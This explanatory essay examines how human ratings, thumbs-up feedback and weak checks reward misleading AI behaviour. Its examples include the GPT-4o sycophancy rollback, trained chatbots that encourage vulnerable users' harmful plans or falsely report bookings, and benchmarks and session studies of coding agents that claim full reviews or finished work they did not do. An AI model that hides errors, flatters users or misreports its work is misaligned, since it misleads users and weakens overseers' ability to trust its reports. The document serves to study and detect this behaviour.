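A perfectly careful rater can still reward the wrong behaviour if some of the evidence is missing. Suppose that, in the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, an installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, and a failure with a hidden error message −6, because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0.

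The rater sees only a log. If it contains no message about the software, the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the silence at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The averages are then:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 2.0 | 4.7 |
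| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but gets the best rating. The rater knows that a visible error means failure, but if no error is shown, there might not have been one. Even a rater who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure would rate the assistant that hides errors at 3.5. Showing errors gets a higher rating only when the rater puts that chance above about 83%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because raters with the same beliefs would judge the same log the same way.

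General suspicion can also mislead raters. In the version of the example with needlessly long logs, a successful installation produces no message, so a rater who assumes that the missing message means skipped work will favour the assistant that prints the logs.

In principle, developers could correct for what the raters couldn't see. Lang and colleagues show that this requires knowing what raters believe when evidence is missing, and that even this knowledge is sometimes not enough. In the installation example, a success looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from any set of ratings how the user values each case. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, the correction produced the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three to luck.

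### How far training still depends on human ratings

Developers can reward results directly when an automatic check exists, for example by running a program's tests or a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this from learning a reward from people. An automatic check that rewards wrong answers is badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what raters preferred.

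Human ratings are still widely used. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) calls RLHF a predominant way to align language models with human preferences, and Shapira and colleagues describe fitting a reward model to human comparisons as standard. Neither paper measures how much of a current model's training depends on ratings. That share probably varies by task, since code and mathematics are much easier to check automatically than advice or tone.

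Developers can also have another language model judge the outputs, perhaps against written rules. That avoids some human biases, but language models can also reward false claims, as the raters in the simulated shop did. Automatic checks can fail in the same way if they cover too little. In the programming experiment, the proxy was an automatic check with two tests per problem. Training on those two tests raised approval but left correctness almost unchanged, while training on the full set of tests raised correctness.

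## Thumbs-up ratings in deployed chat assistants

Many chat assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The ratings cost the operator nothing and come from the people who asked the questions, whereas Wen and colleagues had to pay people to judge answers to someone else's questions. An operator can use the ratings to choose between two versions of an assistant and to train the assistant to get more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI did both with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, then withdrew the update within days.

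### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and decides how much weight each one gets. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

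For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving fresher data and memory, which carries information about a user from one chat to the next. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company initially believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how harmless changes can combine in this way, a user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. Each reply's total is the weighted sum of its two scores.

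| Weight on main signal | Weight on user feedback | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.575 |

The frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one if the developer only adds user feedback or only halves the weight on the main signal, but the flattering reply scores higher if the developer does both.

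Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a few users in an A/B test, which tracks thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

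OpenAI had good A/B test results but also a vague unease about the update. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to judge it. If the training taught the model to flatter people, the flattery would look like an improvement in the test.

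The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, so feedback may have helped reveal a problem that it had hidden in the trial. The episode shows that approval misled a large operator, but the size of the effect is unclear because OpenAI did not report, in either of its two accounts, how much more sycophantic the model had become or how far its ratings had risen.

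In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. In the second, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and giving more weight to what expert testers notice. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to tell users about even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

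### Simulated users in 2024

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. The background information about these users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

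Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This would have been hard to detect in an A/B test. If 2% of users switch from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up and no one else does, the average rating rises by two points and the new version looks slightly better. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem either, since the model scored about the same as before.

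In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error the user couldn't see. Training taught it to tell users the booking had succeeded, much like the assistant that hides error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

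The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It does identify a risk that the model will adapt to a user's weaknesses, which paid ratings mostly avoid. A user who has just described a personal problem has given the model a good deal of information about themselves, whereas the model usually has none about a paid rater.

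### Thumbs ratings for conversations with Claude

The best evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* and distinguish three kinds:

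| Kind | What could happen | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The assistant's moral views replace the user's own | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant |
| Action distortion | The user acts in ways that don't fit their values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

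The word "potential" matters, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards.

The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers studied summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading individual ones.

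Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports action distortion at 1 in 6,000 and mild cases at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

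Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of a separate set of 563,612 conversations rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds.

The paper plots the thumbs-up rates for flagged conversations without stating the figures, but they can be at most 20.2 points above the baseline of 79.8%. Even if every flagged conversation had received a thumbs-up, conversations with a thumbs-up would be flagged only 1.25 times as often as rated conversations overall (100 divided by 79.8), so a thumbs-up is at most a weak warning sign.

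Thumbs-down conversations, where an operator would naturally look for problems, can be a poor place to find them. If 85% of flagged conversations got a thumbs-up, only 15% would have a thumbs-down, compared with 20.2% of all rated conversations. The operator would then find more flagged conversations by reading rated conversations at random than by reading the same number of thumbs-down ones.

Ratings differed when the transcript showed that the potential had become real, for example when the user said they had acted on the advice. Ratings were substantially below the baseline when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, but above it when users had adopted a false belief. Some of those users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of the belief, and most still held it.

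Anthropic's announcement, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, says that users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on the output. This is too general because it leaves out users who acted on a false belief and remained satisfied.

### Other explanations for the higher ratings

People may like being misled or told what to do, which is the simplest explanation for these results, but several features of the data could also produce at least part of the pattern.

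Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so two equally satisfied groups can produce different shares of positive ratings. Suppose 1,000 people have a flagged conversation, 1,000 have an ordinary one, and 700 in each group are pleased. After ordinary conversations, 4% of the pleased users and 3% of the others leave a rating, which gives 28 thumbs up and 9 thumbs down, or 76% positive. Flagged conversations are often personal, and gratitude leads 6% of the pleased users to rate them, while the others still rate at 3%. That gives 42 thumbs up and 9 thumbs down, or 82% positive.

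The dates of the conversations also matter. Positive ratings rose from an average of about 78% of all ratings in the months up to May 2025 to about 83% afterwards. Flagged conversations became more common over the same period, so more of them come from the months with higher ratings. If the flagging rate had doubled after May, this alone would put flagged conversations nearly one point above the overall baseline. If every flagged conversation came from the later months, it would account for about three points. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period, which does not adjust for date.

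Another problem is that whether a conversation is flagged depends partly on how the user reacts. Under the grading instructions for value judgement distortion, a conversation counts as appropriate if the user keeps questioning the assistant, and as more serious if the user accepts everything. People who argue with an assistant are presumably less likely to give it a thumbs-up, so some of the link between flagging and approval would exist even if nobody preferred the flagged behaviour. The low ratings for actions that users regretted have a similar explanation, because those cases were often identified by expressions of regret.

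The classifier also makes mistakes. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, but by that measure, grading a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. A reader commenting on Anthropic's announcement suggested that the false alarm rate alone could exceed the low rates reported. The classifier found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 1,500 false alarms. Random mistakes would make the difference in ratings look smaller than it is. But if the classifier tended to mistake warm, supportive conversations for harmful ones, it could create a difference where none existed.

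The finding still shows that an operator can't count on a thumbs-down to reveal these behaviours. Sharma and colleagues argue that if users had noticed and disliked them, their ratings should have been lower, and they weren't.

The researchers also tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model, which they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. So the preference model didn't favour disempowering replies the way the thumbs ratings appeared to, but it didn't make them much less common either.

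### Experiments with sycophantic advice

An experiment can avoid the problem that only some users choose to rate by assigning people to an assistant at random and asking all of them for a rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this with 2,405 people in the United States. To measure how common sycophancy was, they first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

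In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes. They read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community's verdict. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Half got a sycophantic model, which endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

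The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
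| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. A company that compared the two versions by ratings or likely return visits would have chosen the sycophantic one. But participants who got sycophantic replies were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

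Changing the tone or apparent author of the advice did not significantly change how much it influenced people. Participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much. Labelling the chatbot as an AI therefore seems unlikely to reduce its influence.

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are the closest to real use. That experiment is also the hardest to interpret, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the imagined disputes, the community had at least given a verdict. All three experiments measured what people intended or wrote straight after getting the advice, not what later happened to the relationships.

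Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement only with disapproval. They left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In its experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same measures as willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but the second is a reason not to attribute the whole effect to flattery.

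### Whether users would regret it

Adults may reasonably want sympathy after a fight with a friend, or to be told what to do when they are tired, and a high rating may then mean that the assistant did its task. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself and comparing it to trusting a doctor.

The difference between a disempowering reply and one that isn't can be small. In one of the paper's own test cases, a parent asked whether to give in to a three-year-old who was screaming because the television had gone off. Both replies advised holding firm and suggested what to say. The grader classed one as disempowering because it gave direct instructions, while the other added that the parent knew the child best. The preference model scored the direct reply higher, and many parents would probably prefer it too.

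Ibrahim and colleagues' results also support the argument to some extent. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have known what they were choosing. If OpenAI's plan to let users pick a personality is meant to reduce sycophancy, these results also count against it.

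The argument is much weaker when people mistake support for an impartial opinion, because they haven't chosen sympathy over advice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, the sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

Evidence of later regret would help separate these cases. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 conversations in which users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or family. Many of these users regretted it, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". These conversations show that regret happens, but not how often, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot, and people who were glad they sent one may not return either.

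A better study would contact a random sample of users a few weeks later, whether or not they had left a rating. It would ask whether they had acted on the advice, how things turned out and whether they would want the same kind of reply again. It would also need a comparison group randomly assigned to get a different style of advice, since people sometimes regret following good advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest experiment so far, a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most participants discussed personal problems with an assigned AI 12 times, and the rest used no AI. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral AI did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives,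 at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being.

This small negative effect appeared in an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. Participants continued to rate the AI highly and may not have connected it with how they felt about their friends, so a survey that asked only whether they regretted using it could have missed the effect.

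Regret is an even worse test when an assistant has confirmed a false belief. The users in Sharma and colleagues' data who became convinced of conspiracies mostly kept believing in them, and one thanked Claude for "saving the day". If asked again after a month, such users might well give another thumbs-up. Finding these failures requires checking whether what the assistant told them was true.

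## Coding agents' reports of finished work

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, and its software can log each step. Reviewers can use the log to check whether what the agent told the user was true, which is much harder to do with advice about a relationship. The agent usually finishes by writing a short report of what it changed and whether the change works. Many developers decide from this report whether to accept the work, so acceptance is an approval signal.

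An agent's report of its work matters more as agents write more of the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had opted in to logging. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project, a way of working known as vibe coding. The share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that vibe coders review little of the code, so the report may be their main reason for accepting it. The next agent to work on the project may rely on the report too.

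Yang and colleagues describe a SWE-chat session in which a developer was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program access them. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors, and objected. The agent then re-examined the routine and found that it had run without creating any tables. It had discarded every chunk of SQL, the language used to write database commands, because each chunk began with a comment.

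The agent had made a real change to the code, and a developer who only skimmed it would have seen a plausible fix. Restarting the server exposed the problem at once. Other claims, such as having read every file in a project, take much more work to check.

### Reviews that left files unopened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests agents for overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files and checked that a model could find each one when it read only the relevant files.

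| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
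| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That made 1,140 runs.

The rule for coverage was lenient. An agent got credit for a whole file if its tools returned one line that appeared in no other file. A keyword search or a read by a subagent (a second agent that the first one assigns part of the work) could be enough. Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file unopened. Among the runs that got credit for every file, 17.8% had seen less than half of the lines.

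An agent can have good reasons to read selectively, so an unopened file isn't always a failure. Smyth and colleagues instructed the agent to explain the scope of its review, then had a judge model compare each report with the list of unopened files to see whether the agent had disclosed them. In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The researchers call both misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The table shows the number of runs out of 100 for each model, or out of 40 for Gemini.

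| Model | Left files unopened | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
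| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra's report was less blatant. It truthfully said that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but left out that it had never opened 85 of them. The agents could always have reported their work honestly. Claude Opus 5 once wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest unread group as the main gap in its review.

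Suppose a developer trusts every report that doesn't mention a gap. There were 622 misleading reports and 366 reports from runs that opened every file. If none of those 366 mentioned a gap, the developer would be wrong about 622 of 988 reviews, or 63%. That is only slightly below the base failure rate of 67.9%, so a report with no mention of a gap was very weak evidence that the review was complete.

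Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The false claims probably didn't cause the difference. Runs with unopened files missed 57.5% of defects overall, and those that admitted the gap missed 76.8%, partly because many were proof reviews, whose defects were hard to find. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim is harmful because it leaves the reader no reason to check the unopened files.

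Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs across six of the models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them, and agents reported 69.6% of the defects instead of 49.9%. Incomplete reviews were misleading more often with subagents (93.8% compared with 80.7%), but there were fewer of them, so misleading reviews fell from 46% of runs to about 30%.

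These rates come from demanding tasks and don't measure how often agents misreport ordinary work. The researchers developed the tasks largely by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### False claims in real sessions

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where they could. After excluding unsuitable reports, they had 435. In 162 of these (37.24%), at least one claim was *unfaithful*, meaning the agent's records contradicted it or didn't support it. A hundred reports had two or more such claims.

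One wrong detail is enough to make a report count, so this figure is not the share of tasks that failed. In another session the researchers describe, an agent created four to-do files that were fine, but it reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10.

The Transluce Docent Team's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a much stricter threshold. A judge model read whole transcripts from SWE-chat, including the agent's reasoning where it was logged, and looked for reports that made the work seem more complete or better tested than it was. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code running in a live product. It found severe cases in 1.8% of sessions. The two results are compatible because most false claims are neither flagrant nor very harmful.

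Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. The researchers classified 339 claims, some of which fit more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the change had gone to the wrong repository |
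| Misreported observation | 13.3% | A wrong count of files |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A guess about why audio was silent, presented as fact |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A new version reported as healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

In the first example, the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result. The user wanted it added to an existing pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval), but the agent uploaded it somewhere else. An evaluator who looked only at the tests would have recorded a success.

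Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in a random sample from other sessions. The broken software may have annoyed some of them more than the report did.

### Checking reports automatically

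Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log of everything before the report, but nothing from afterwards, so it can't use the user's complaint as a clue. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the categories of false claim in the table.

For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled. The published accuracy rates imply these counts:

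| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 (87%) | 289 (60%) |
| False alarms, out of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

The paper's main measure is macro-F1, which was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simple request. F1 for unfaithful claims is the harmonic mean of the share of unfaithful claims found and the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for faithful claims.

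A developer could run such a check before reading a report, but nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions. The researchers also warn that their labels and the detector may share errors, and that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

Checking claims also doesn't reveal what a report leaves out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks. A model with the full record answered 92.7% of them correctly, while one with only the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly. For 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap at the end was still 34.8 percentage points.

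A summary has to omit most of what happened, and many of the missing facts wouldn't matter to the developer. But the gap was still about 36 points on the questions that two other models picked out as relevant to supervising the work. In one session, the agent had noticed that a password change could cause a server error for some users. None of its reports made this clear, so a developer who accepted the work would have had no reason to ask about it.

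### Failures that nobody complains about

Much of the evidence from real use comes from users' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for misalignment, defined as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model extracted possible cases with supporting quotations, and a second pass discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support the claim, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

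The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 38.3% of episodes and misreported its own work in 22.6%. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The problem was visibly solved during the conversation in only 9.3% of episodes, and in nine out of ten of those the agent acted only after the developer objected.

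From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, but the share that involved false reports rose. This doesn't show that false reports became more frequent. For example, if episodes fall from 100 to 60 per 1,000 turns while the share with false reports rises from 20% to 25%, false reports fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 turns. Tang and colleagues studied code-editor and command-line sessions, and the rise in share was not statistically significant within either kind. Command-line sessions had a higher share of false reports and became more common over the period, which may explain part of the overall increase.

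The number of complaints depends on how carefully people check as well as on how often agents fail. Suppose agents make 100 false reports a month and developers test half of them, which leads to 50 complaints. If developers later test only a quarter, complaints fall to 25 even though agents still make 100 false reports. The other 75 don't appear in the complaint data. Tang and colleagues exclude such silent failures by design, and Yang and colleagues' sample of challenged claims also misses them. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this problem because the researchers checked every report in it, whether or not anyone had objected.

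It isn't clear whether people who vibe code check the agent's work less. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts in every kind of session, but vibe coders kept 65.0% of the agent's lines, compared with 55.9% when developer and agent wrote the code together. The agent's code may have been better suited to the task, or the developers may have examined it less closely. An automated scan found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the vibe-coded work.

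Research on ordinary chatbots suggests that silent failures are common. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 63% were labeled as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures, and the problem was plainly visible in only 12%. Many of these conversations had only one question and one answer, so the user had little opportunity to react. In longer conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem in half of the failures.

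Complaints also come disproportionately from skilled users. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) grouped people by how skilfully they used a chatbot. Among the least skilled, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled, who more often pushed back and refined their requests. A company that relies on complaints to find failures would therefore learn most about skilled users, who are best able to protect themselves.

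A random sample of SWE-chat can still miss sessions that developers abandoned, because those sessions may leave no saved work for the dataset to collect. A judge model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 65.9.

### Whether training rewards apparent success

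Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) offers an explanation for misleading reports. If a task is hard to check, the grader that scores an agent's attempts in training may have to judge by appearances, like the raters in Lang and colleagues' example. An agent that skips a difficult part without mentioning it can then score higher than one that tries and visibly fails. Over many tasks, training would favour whatever makes work look successful. Greenblatt suspects that this produces habits and motivated reasoning, without a deliberate plan to deceive.

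The essay's evidence comes mostly from Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually long and difficult tasks. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. In another, Greenblatt wanted existing code converted to a different way of running. The agent added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. When asked directly whether it had made the conversion, the agent said it hadn't.

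One rival explanation is limited attention. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early when its context window (the amount of text a model can hold at once) was nearly full, and that Opus 4.6, which has a larger window, had less trouble. But a full window can't explain much of what happened in OverclaimBench. The files for the security audit took up 3.5% of the smallest window among the eight commercial models. Yet in one audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and reported reading the full source code.

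A model can also overlook information that fits in its context window. But when Xu and colleagues asked agents direct questions about their own work, 93.6% of the agents' answers were correct, so they could usually retrieve the information. If inattention were the only cause, agents should also sometimes report finished work as unfinished. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, found errors in only one direction, though in a small sample. All nine final reports that the record didn't support claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Training on human writing might cause the same pattern if people mostly write such summaries about finished work.

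Ambiguous instructions account for some failures. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of all their episodes to unclear or incomplete instructions. An agent asked to review a project might reasonably read only the important files. That would explain the unopened files in OverclaimBench, but not why an agent would report having read them.

An agent may also wrongly report success because it has seen no sign of failure. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 manage orders and staff requests in business software. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Faulty code produced an error message, but a bad business decision usually didn't. One agent had to order only from American suppliers. Its code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names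 instead of checking their addresses, and it ran without an error.

This explanation fits the database fix well, since the agent apparently saw no error until the user restarted the server. It doesn't fit false claims about which files an agent has read, because the agent's own record shows which ones it read. Greenblatt's hypothesis is most useful for explaining this second kind of false report. Smyth and colleagues suggest a variant in which no grader ever rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported, the agents never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying it was finished.

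A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, reward only one of them for accurate reports, and compare how often each overstates its work. Wen and colleagues' control experiment made a similar comparison, but with small models on short tasks rather than agents on long ones.

### What developers' system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model and what problems it found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding use.

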